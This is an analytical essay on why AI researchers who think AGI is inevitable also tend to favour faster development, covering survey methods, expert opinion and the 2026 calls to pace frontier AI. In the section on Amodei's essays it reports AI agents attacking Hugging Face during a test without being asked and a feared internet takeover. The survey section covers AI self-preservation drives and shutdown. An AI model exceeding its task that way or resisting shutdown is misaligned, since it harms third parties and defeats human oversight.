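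Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons found a complication in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012). Their participants read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some also read that the new limits would definitely come into force, and others that there was still a small chance they would not. A control group read nothing about a new law. Compared with the control group, participants who thought the law was certain liked the limits more, while those who thought it was nearly certain liked them less. In a second experiment, about restricting phone use while driving, people valued the freedom to use their phones less when its loss was certain and more when it was almost certain.

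Neither paper was about AI or experts, so applying them to AI researchers is speculative. If Laurin and colleagues' result carries over, approval should be highest among researchers who think AGI is absolutely certain and lower among those who put its probability at 95%. The published UCL figures combine "agree" with "strongly agree", which would hide this difference.

People can also approve of something without wanting it soon, as a driver may come to accept a lower speed limit without hoping it starts tomorrow. Rationalisation fits poorly with the UCL finding that believers were more likely than non-believers to name existential risk as their main worry, since people who had talked themselves into liking AGI should find it less frightening. Finally, the drivers and voters in these experiments had an outcome imposed on them, while AI researchers are helping to produce theirs.

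### What follows from "it will come"

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but never stop. Even if AGI is inevitable in this sense, people would still care a great deal about when it arrives and whether anyone has prepared to guide it.

Calling for faster development makes sense only if people can change when AGI arrives. If human choices can bring it forward, other choices can presumably delay it. The story of Hall and Héroult doesn't contradict this, because it shows only that one inventor's refusal would have made little difference to the history of aluminium. Neither of their governments had any reason to decide against the process, so we can't tell from the story what would have happened if both had.

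Whether to hurry depends on the harm and benefit of a delay, not on whether AGI is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues emphasise cures for people alive today, so we can make a rough calculation on their terms. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose, very generously, that AGI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would be worth accepting if it reduced the chance that AGI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction, while someone who thinks the extra year would make AGI no safer should want to hurry.

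The obvious reply is that competition prevents any one company or country from choosing the date alone. If a company six months ahead of its closest rival stops work for a year and the rival keeps going, AGI arrives only six months later than it would have, and someone else controls it. Barnett and colleagues make the same point about states, arguing that any nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, points to money already committed. In *Import AI 458*, he notes that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in computing facilities for future systems, and he concludes that some future progress is "already locked in". He infers that people need to face what continued success would mean, which is very different from saying that they should go faster.

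Competition gives each rival a reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't give the whole group a reason to hurry, because nobody would lose their place if everyone slowed down equally. Someone who takes the race seriously therefore has as much reason to want an agreement between the competitors as to want their own side to move faster. Kulveit objects on these grounds that the Mechanize essay leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that people can advance some technologies ahead of others, known as differential technology development, even if they can't prevent any of them forever.

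Agreements of this kind are hard to reach and harder to enforce. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports Barnett and colleagues, because states did not give the weapons up. But only nine countries have them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945, so governments kept a good deal of influence over how widely the technology spread and what happened to it afterwards.

The race is also an odd reason for an individual researcher to agree that AI "should be developed as quickly as possible", because the survey statement covers everyone's AI. An American and a Chinese researcher may both agree because each wants their own country to win, but then each would be happy for the other country's laboratories to slow down. A university researcher who agrees has no company's lead to protect.

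### What technical knowledge can settle

Even if AGI had to come quickly, it wouldn't follow that experts should oversee it. An engineer can predict which fields a new dam would flood, but that expertise doesn't determine whose fields *ought* to be flooded or how much compensation the owners should get. AI raises many similar questions, such as whether cheaper services justify the loss of a particular group's jobs. Altman's essay implicitly accepts this, since it leaves the distribution of wealth to politics.

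Experts may also have less authority over the forecast than it seems. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed". They also describe a long dispute between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis over whether technological progress keeps growing exponentially or levels off in an S-shaped curve. Modis has probably fitted more S-shaped curves to data than anyone else. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. He had warned that the forecast was only notional, but it shows that mastering the method does little to guarantee accurate long-run forecasts.

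Fisher and Severini conclude that these debates need a wider range of experts, including political theorists and philosophers of history, science and technology. This would correct an imbalance, but it would still leave the discussion to experts rather than give citizens a vote.

People who are enthusiastic about AI do not always trust experts to control it either. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the investor Marc Andreessen accuses some executives who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would protect a cartel of government-approved companies from competition. He supports AI but objects to putting a few expert firms in charge of it.

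The argument from competition is also in tension with the argument for expert control. If the race forces every company to move as fast as it can, its experts can't do much to steer AGI, because every careful choice that takes time will help a rival. Experts can steer only if important things about AGI are still open to choice, and in that case people outside the companies can reasonably ask to take part in choosing.

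### The same belief among people with no influence

Members of the public sometimes say that nobody can stop AI, but they tend to say it in a very different mood. In the 2019 study *Scary Robots*, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed 1,078 people from a British online panel and weighted the answers to represent the population. Of the respondents, 61.8% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. When asked why, one replied that advances in technology would happen "regardless if it's negative or positive". About 30% mentioned their lack of technical expertise, and a similar share said that nobody asks for their views. Another respondent, who plainly didn't want to leave AI to the experts, wrote, "Our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence".

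The survey also asked how likely people thought eight scenarios were and how they felt about each. The answers don't suggest that people simply come to like what they expect. The scenario that the most people thought likely, AI making daily life easier, was also the most exciting. But the second was smarter weapons, which 42% thought likely, and twice as many people were concerned about them (34%) as excited (17%). The third was people relying too much on machines, which would replace them in jobs and relationships. 35% thought this likely, 51% were concerned and only 8% were excited.

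Cave and colleagues asked only people who had already said they had no influence over AI to explain their answer, so anyone who believed AI was unstoppable but still felt influential had no chance to say so. The results therefore can't show that determinism makes people feel powerless. The researchers also don't report how many answers were determinist, or whether the people who gave them were more worried than the rest.

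The answers show that people who believe technology can't be stopped can be resigned and distrustful as easily as they can want it built fast. The difference may come from a person's position as much as from the belief. One respondent in the British survey asked who was going to listen to an 80-year-old, whereas a researcher who thinks AI can't be stopped can at least join a laboratory building it.

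## The view that expecting AGI is a reason for caution and outside oversight

Some researchers who joined a lab building advanced AI now want the whole industry to be able to slow down. They expect very powerful AI soon, much as the founders of Mechanize expect full automation, but they see that prospect as a reason to be more careful.

They argue first that preparing is worth more the likelier AGI is. Safety research and testing cost money now and help only if dangerous systems arrive. Suppose that preparing costs one unit and would prevent five units of harm if AGI came. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance can expect to prevent only half a unit, which isn't worth the cost, while someone who thinks AGI is inevitable can expect to prevent all five. People who expect AGI also can't use the easiest excuse for doing nothing, that the problem may never arise. A more powerful technology would do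 more harm if it went wrong, which makes preparing more worthwhile, and would leave less chance of correcting a mistake afterwards.

Preparation also takes time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. Studying the dangers of AI on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn from them, and Amodei believes that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better case for delay than most because it specifies how researchers would use the extra time.

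The last step in the argument is that someone outside the company should judge whether a system is safe. A company that holds back a model loses the sales but shares the benefit of its caution with everyone else. It also knows more about its models than outsiders do and has a financial reason to interpret the evidence favourably. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules requiring large developers to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to the news site The Decoder, a rating and assignment system would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator.

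This argument holds even if AGI isn't inevitable. At a 50% chance of AGI, preparing would still mean giving up one unit to prevent 2.5 units of harm. But the argument does depend on AGI being hard to control. A researcher who is certain that AGI is coming but expects it to be a tool that is easy to control has little reason to wait. The UCL finding that believers worry more about existential risk fits the argument, but it doesn't show how the worried believers want AI to be developed or governed.

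### When experts want AGI, and what else they believe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more directly about timing. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also included around 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, an AI safety programme that also funded his survey. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship.

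Of the respondents, 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% worked on AI safety and 8.1% chose "other". These percentages correspond to whole numbers of people only if about 86 answered the question, and 87 people reached the last third of the questionnaire. The averages for safety researchers are consistent with a group of only seven people.

Field defined AGI for his respondents as "AI systems that are better at STEM research than the best human scientists", possibly with other advanced abilities. He then asked them to rate nine statements from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree". He had drawn the statements from 42 interviews by the researcher Vael Gates, using the language model Claude to extract the main objections.

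| Statement, slightly shortened | Share of all who agreed | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
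| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

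The safety researchers were the most convinced that AGI is close enough to worry about, and the only group that leaned towards thinking existing methods can produce it. They were also the most worried, and most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", which fits the view that expecting AGI is a reason for caution.

That result still comes from roughly seven people. The gap between them and the academics on whether catastrophic risks are overstated is about three and a half times what chance would typically produce, so the small sample alone doesn't explain it. Recruitment might, since people join a safety fellowship because they already think AI is both powerful and dangerous. A group drawn mainly from one will therefore hold both beliefs, whether or not the first led to the second.

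Field also asked everyone when we should build AGI. The options were never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and developing more powerful and general systems "as fast as possible". No option won broad support. Field writes that "36" of the industry professionals preferred rapid development, presumably meaning 36%, or about five people.

He then checked which answers went together and drew the results as a network. A line joins two answers if their correlation is statistically significant and at least 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Field sees two world views in the network. In one, AI is a controllable tool. People who believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think that we can switch them off and that the risks are overstated, and to want AGI sooner. In the other, AI is an agent that may escape control. People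 who expect AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tend to want researchers to be concerned about catastrophe and to put more weight on precaution.

Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs" 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI. But "world view" may be too strong a term for some of the links between answers, since a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

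What respondents thought AGI would be like was therefore closely connected with when they wanted it. It is less clear whether thinking AGI was coming was also connected with when they wanted it. Field's network includes only the beliefs with the strongest correlations, and the statement that existing methods can produce AGI is not among them. He also measured whether people thought AGI was distant and feasible, not whether they thought it was inevitable. None of the nine statements was about who should oversee AI.

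Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Of his respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

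This explanation resembles the deficit model, with AI researchers in place of the uninformed public. It has a similar weakness, because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about the dangers, which would produce the same correlation. Field also had respondents read one of four short texts and then rate the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology and one was a magazine article that avoided AGI, and respondents' answers barely changed. A short text can't replace a year's reading, but the result doesn't support the idea that information would change many minds.

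### Interviews about AI that does AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) later asked researchers for their reasons at greater length, interviewing 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews covered AI that can do AI research and the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which such AI designs better versions of itself, which then do the same.

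Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, they said it would amplify the other risks, because faster progress would bring every dangerous ability sooner. In 17, they feared that people and institutions would fail to keep up.

Yet 20 out of 25 does not mean 80% of AI researchers, because the sample leans towards people who take the idea seriously. The team invited 182 researchers. It recruited seven of the 25 interviewees through publications on self-improvement and related ideas, and ten more through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. The team did look for people who disagreed, and two interviewees clearly dismissed the premise.

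The split between companies and universities is more informative. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were less worried. A former researcher at one of these companies said people there were confident because they had seen first-hand how fast AI improved and how earlier objections turned out to be false. This confidence counts against O'Donovan and colleagues' claim that researchers closest to the technology are the most uncertain. Some interviewees explained the split differently, saying that firm believers leave academia to join these companies and that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate.

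The people who shared the worry disagreed about how governance should address it. Interviewees were divided on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crossed them. The more precisely a rule defines the limit, for instance as a test score, the less it captures the danger people have in mind. One company researcher thought getting companies to verify their compliance would be "a nightmare". Another feared that a threshold chosen now might ban useful progress for no reason and look silly later.

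Sceptics of red lines often preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. According to the paper's abstract, which gives no number, "almost all" participants favoured measures of this kind. The results section reports only five who clearly preferred them to fixed limits. Both can be true, since a person can favour reporting without preferring it to fixed limits.

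The interviewers asked whether companies would release AI capable of accelerating research or keep it for themselves, not who *should* have access to the strongest systems. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use. In the results section, however, half of the 20 people with a clear answer expected this, while four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

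Several interviewees disliked what they predicted. One called internal-only use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information". Others worried that the first company or country to automate its research would gain a lead nobody could close. But safety can also be a reason to keep a model private, since a public release lets other people copy its abilities and misuse them. So a researcher may want outsiders to inspect a powerful system without wanting it released to the public.

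### What people inside the companies asked for in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer and blogger Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Jack Clark, quoted earlier as saying that some progress is "already locked in".

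Staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta have signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say AI companies may be close to automating their own research, so AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They also say competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, thinks it is by default in each company's interest to go as fast as possible, even if humanity would be better off otherwise.

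The signatories ask for less than some headlines implied. They want the *ability* to slow down, and the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they don't ask anyone to change pace now. OpenAI's response, quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Someone could sign while hoping that a slowdown is never needed.

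Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. One reason is that AI has started to speed up AI research. The other is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in which nobody had asked them to. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

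- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

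Amodei says explicitly that pacing doesn't mean stopping. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Under Musk's version, the strongest systems would exist but few outsiders could see them, which is more or less what the interviewees feared.

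On 30 November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists the main proposals, which include government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted its own wait, of only 14 days, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

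As of early December, these proposals are still an outline. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the incoming Democratic majority in Congress will probably improve the chances of a law, which Trump could still veto.

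### How far the signatures and essays go

The more than a thousand signatures show that many people who expect very powerful AI also want to be able to slow it down, but not how common this combination is. The companies involved include Google, Microsoft and Meta, which together employ several hundred thousand people. Only a small part of them work on advanced AI, but nobody has counted how many of those declined to sign. Employees who want to go faster had no equivalent letter to sign. Signing was also easier than joining most protests against an industry, because Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive.

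The signatories also didn't say whether they think AGI is inevitable. Someone could ask for tools to change the pace of development and still believe that AGI will come eventually. Amodei comes close to that belief when he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He is perhaps the clearest example of someone who thinks nobody can stop AI but wants a slower pace and outside controls.

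People can support outside controls and still trust experts. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government gets involved. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a similar argument Amodei made in September, that companies should set standards together while legislation catches up. The evaluators are also specialists rather than members of the public. Punto Informatico reports that six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is independent of Anthropic, have had access to the company's new models since mid-October.

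Amodei wants limits on what companies decide for themselves. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He would let American states pass stricter rules than the federal government and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. He also argues that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave time for public debate, but none of the three steps in his plan gives citizens a decision to make.

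A less friendly reading is that company leaders who call for pacing cast doubt on their words by continuing to build. Anthropic released new frontier models in November, the month it first sold shares to the public, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. Amodei replies in *Part 2* that the danger depends heavily on how people build AI, and that many companies can build it, so if a careful company left the field, less careful ones would carry on. By staying, it can show that good practices are affordable and press its rivals to copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practices.

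Amodei also concedes that a leading company influences its rivals more effectively but speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks this concession undermines the strategy, because Anthropic could also influence its rivals from second place, as Amodei acknowledges, and its lead encourages them to race towards superintelligence. thezvi also doubts that the evaluators have received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

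Someone who sincerely wants everyone to slow down may keep building because of competition, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' position this way. But competition is only one of Amodei's three reasons for not stopping. He also expects AI to bring great benefits and believes companies can build it safely, and both reasons would apply even if every competitor stopped. thezvi therefore asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. An answer would distinguish leaders who build because they feel forced to from those who would want AI built anyway.

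Anthropic's delay is some evidence of good faith because the company is giving up time in a close race. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan, reports that Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. But the 14-day wait Anthropic chose for itself is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to impose on everyone. We would expect this equally from a company that worries about falling behind and from one that doesn't want to give up much for its principles.

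Some critics suspect that established companies will end up writing the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, says in the Freedom Bunker article that laws for leading laboratories suit firms that can afford large legal teams, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but objects to letting someone whose company is winning the race set its pace. He also writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", and he wants outside rules because he thinks they can change which kinds of AI are profitable to build.

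## The view that the correlation reflects the questions, the sample or general optimism

The first two explanations differ on how a belief in AGI affects what researchers want, but both require it to have some effect. The UCL team could have found the same correlation without any such effect. Some respondents may tick "agree" whatever a statement says, and others may like AI so much that they agree with anything favourable about it. About 96% of the people the team invited are also missing from the results, and the rest may not be typical.

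If general enthusiasm leads researchers to hold both opinions, then the opinions do go together among researchers, but neither causes the other. If the correlation comes from respondents ticking answers carelessly or from which researchers replied, the two opinions may not be correlated among AI researchers at all.

### Vague statements and easy agreement

O'Donovan and colleagues left "AGI" and "inevitable" undefined, and they accept that respondents will have understood terms in different ways. If people misread a statement at random, that would not explain the correlation, because random misreading makes a correlation look smaller. Suppose people who believe AGI is inevitable are really 20 percentage points more likely than non-believers to want it built fast, the two groups are the same size, and a fifth of each group misread the statement about inevitability and were counted in the wrong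 one. The survey would then show a gap of only 12 points, because a fifth of the people counted in each group would belong in the other.

Misreadings of "AGI" are a bigger problem when they depend on a person's attitude to AI. An enthusiast may picture a more capable office assistant, think it is certain to come and want it soon. A wary colleague may picture a machine smarter than everyone, doubt that anyone can build it and fear attempts to do so. Both would answer honestly, but the correlation would come from their different interpretations of "AGI". The paper doesn't report what respondents had in mind, so its results can't rule this out.

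The format of the questions could also have produced a correlation. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content "acquiescence." Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) report in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that more than a hundred studies have found it, and they describe three explanations, each with some evidence. Some people are agreeable by temperament and dislike friction. Some assume the researcher believes the statement and defer to them as a person of higher status. Others want to finish quickly, and it takes less effort to think of reasons a statement might be true than reasons it might be false.

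Researchers can test for acquiescence by giving one random group the statement that doctors *usually* discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, and another the statement that doctors *rarely* do. If nobody agrees automatically, the share who agree with the first statement should match the share who disagree with the second, so any excess agreement is acquiescence.

The UCL statements on AGI and on speed both count agreement as the pro-AI answer, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, would push the correlation up. Suppose 10% of the sample agreed with everything, and the two opinions were unrelated among the other 90%. To match the published totals of 51% who call AGI inevitable and 29% who want speed, about 46% of the others would have to call AGI inevitable and 21% would have to want speed. Because those who agreed with everything would be counted in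 both groups, support for speed would be 37% among people who call AGI inevitable and 21% among everyone else, a gap of 16 points due to acquiescence alone. If only 5% agreed with everything, the figures would be 33% and 25%.

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from research on political beliefs. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts asked people in the United States and China 53 questions across six surveys, randomly giving each person either the original wording or its opposite. Some people saw "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and others saw that he did not. On most questions, rates of belief differed between the two versions, sometimes by 40 or 50 percentage points. The bias also affected correlations. For some beliefs, the difference between Republicans and Democrats was half as large with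 the reversed wording. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* reports from 160 tests that acquiescence can badly distort the size of a relationship between two attitudes and can make a positive relationship look negative.

Hill and Roberts suspect that people agree by default when a question is new to them or concerns complicated facts beyond their experience. Whether AGI is inevitable is such a question, even for someone whose job is training neural networks.

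There are good reasons to expect less acquiescence among AI researchers than among the public, though. Acquiescence tends to be more common among people with less education, and more than nine in ten UCL respondents had a graduate degree. Hill and Roberts recall that in the 1950s researchers believed less educated Americans were more authoritarian, until *The American Voter* traced the whole difference to acquiescence. The UCL respondents also filled in an online form, with no interviewer to please, whereas Saris and colleagues drew their data mostly from interviews in people's homes. Age may matter too. *Who agrees more?* (Havan, Halama and colleagues, 2024) found less acquiescence among older people, which the researchers had not expected. And UCL respondents were willing to disagree, since four in ten rejected the fastest possible development. This is only a guess, but I think the share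 who agreed with everything was nearer 5% than 10%.

Acquiescence may have widened the gap on speed between believers and non-believers, but it can't explain the other gaps. Tech Brew reports that believers were more likely to see a net benefit from AI, and that question asked respondents to choose between answers, not to agree with a statement. The two groups also differed in what they worry about, which respondents described in their own words.

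Saris and colleagues recommend "item-specific" questions, in which the answers describe the thing the researcher wants to know. The UCL team could have asked how fast AI should develop, with answers from "much faster than now" to "not at all", instead of asking whether people agree that it should develop as quickly as possible. This would also separate people who want AI to develop slightly slower from those who want to abolish it, whom the published figures may count together as disagreeing. In experiments across many European countries, item-specific questions gave much better data than agree-disagree ones. However, *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) finds little evidence that rewriting the answers this way improves data quality.

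Another remedy is to make respondents choose between two opposing positions, so that they cannot agree with everything. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy organisation, did this in most of its policy questions by pairing each option with the strongest objection to it.

### Optimists who agree with both statements

General optimism about AI could produce a correlation even if every respondent read the questions carefully. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 researchers, 500 are optimistic about AI and 500 are not. Among the optimists, 70% think AGI is inevitable and 50% want it built fast. Among the others, the figures are 30% and 10%. Within each group, researchers who think AGI is inevitable are as likely to want it built fast as those who don't.

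| Group | People | Want speed | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Optimists who are believers | 350 | 175 | 50% |
| Optimists who are non-believers | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| Others who are believers | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Others who are non-believers | 350 | 35 | 10% |
| All believers | 500 | 190 | 38% |
| All non-believers | 500 | 110 | 22% |

In the last two rows, believers are much keener on speed than non-believers, but only because 70% of believers are optimists, compared with 30% of non-believers. Persuading an optimist in this example that AGI can be stopped would not change her views on speed. The example's totals, 50% believers and 30% in favour of speed, are close to the real UCL totals, which give no reason to think the example unrealistic.

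The example depends on optimism strongly affecting both answers. When the two halves are the same size and half of all respondents are believers, the gap optimism creates equals the difference in belief multiplied by the difference in support for speed. Here that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 points. If optimists were only 20 points more likely to hold each opinion, the gap would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 points. A mild tendency among optimists to agree with both statements therefore can't explain a large gap, which is one reason the missing percentages for each group matter so much.

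The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation found that "optimist" and "pessimist" researchers report different views on AI, but its summary does not give the size of the differences. There is also experimental evidence that a change in optimism can shift policy opinions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. The participants were members of the public thinking about energy and the climate, and AI researchers probably have firmer opinions, but the result makes optimism a credible common cause of the correlated views.

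General optimism could still explain the correlation, because believers could be more optimistic overall than non-believers even though they were more likely to name existential risk as their main worry. The question asked everyone for a worry, and only 1.4% replied that they had none. An optimistic researcher who expects AGI would still need an answer, and a danger from AGI is a natural one.

Controlling for optimism raises a more serious difficulty, because belief in AGI may be the reason for someone's optimism. A researcher who becomes convinced that AGI is coming may start to expect cures for many diseases, and want AI sooner because of those cures. Comparing only believers and non-believers who are equally optimistic would then hide a real effect of her belief. It would be better to control for a trait that is less likely to come from views about AGI, such as a person's attitude to technology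 in general.

The UCL paper does not report whether optimistic believers support building AGI fast more than equally optimistic non-believers do. That comparison would test the worked example directly.

### Employers, countries and careers

Working for an AI company could also influence both answers. Such companies attract people who expect AGI. Their staff hear about it constantly and may own shares that gain value when progress is faster. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* points out that AI companies and entrepreneurs have an obvious interest in making the technology look inevitable, because they earn their living from its adoption.

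The UCL sample had too few company researchers for where people work to explain much by itself. Suppose company researchers made up 20% of respondents, and that 75% of them were believers, compared with 45% of everyone else, and 53% wanted speed, compared with 23%. The totals would still be 51% believers and 29% wanting speed. Even with differences this large, if the two opinions were unrelated within each sector, 32% of believers would want speed, compared with 26% of the rest, a gap of 6 points. Where people work is even less likely to explain the gap on existential risk. Karanam reports that researchers in universities and industry named that risk about equally often, so a difference in where believers work would not make them more likely to name it.

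The effect of country is harder to assess. If researchers in some countries are more enthusiastic about AI in general, the pooled figures will show a correlation even if none exists within any country. O'Donovan and colleagues checked whether researchers based in the UK differed from the others on any major issue and found no substantial divergence. But the UK supplied only about a tenth of those who named a country, and the check doesn't show whether researchers in China or India, where about 430 respondents worked, differ from those in the United States. The way people answer surveys may also vary between countries, and Hill and Roberts found large acquiescence effects in their Chinese surveys.

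Seniority could also strengthen the correlation. Doctoral students who entered the field after ChatGPT may be more likely to expect AGI than professors who remember earlier disappointments, and may also be more impatient for results. Seniority could equally weaken the correlation if younger researchers worry more about their jobs. The paper doesn't break down responses to either statement by age or seniority.

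### Who chose to answer

A low response rate does not by itself create a false correlation. Suppose half of researchers think AGI is inevitable, and 8% of them reply to a survey because the topic interests them, while only 4% of the others reply. Two thirds of the replies would then come from researchers who think AGI is inevitable, so the survey would overstate how common that belief is. But if 30% of each group wants AGI built fast, and that preference doesn't affect who replies, the survey would still correctly show no correlation between the two views.

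The trouble starts when a *combination* of views makes people reply. Suppose 8% of believers who want speed answer, perhaps because they are keen to spread their views, and 4% of everyone else. The survey would then receive these replies:

| | Want speed | Do not | Share who want speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Believers | 120 | 140 | 46% |
| Non-believers | 60 | 140 | 30% |

The survey would now show a 16-point gap that doesn't exist among the 10,000 researchers. The bias can also go the other way. If the believers who *don't* want speed replied twice as often instead, perhaps because they were frightened and wanted someone to listen, only 18% of believers in the survey would want speed, compared with 30% of non-believers.

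O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection took place, since people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, raised a similar concern about a different survey, by the research group AI Impacts. She ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't respond to strangers who email her with more work. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she speculates that such surveys attract people who have less email to answer or strongly want to be heard, and so tend to draw more junior people. The UCL sample is therefore probably unusual, but we can't tell from this alone whether its correlation is wrong, or in which direction.

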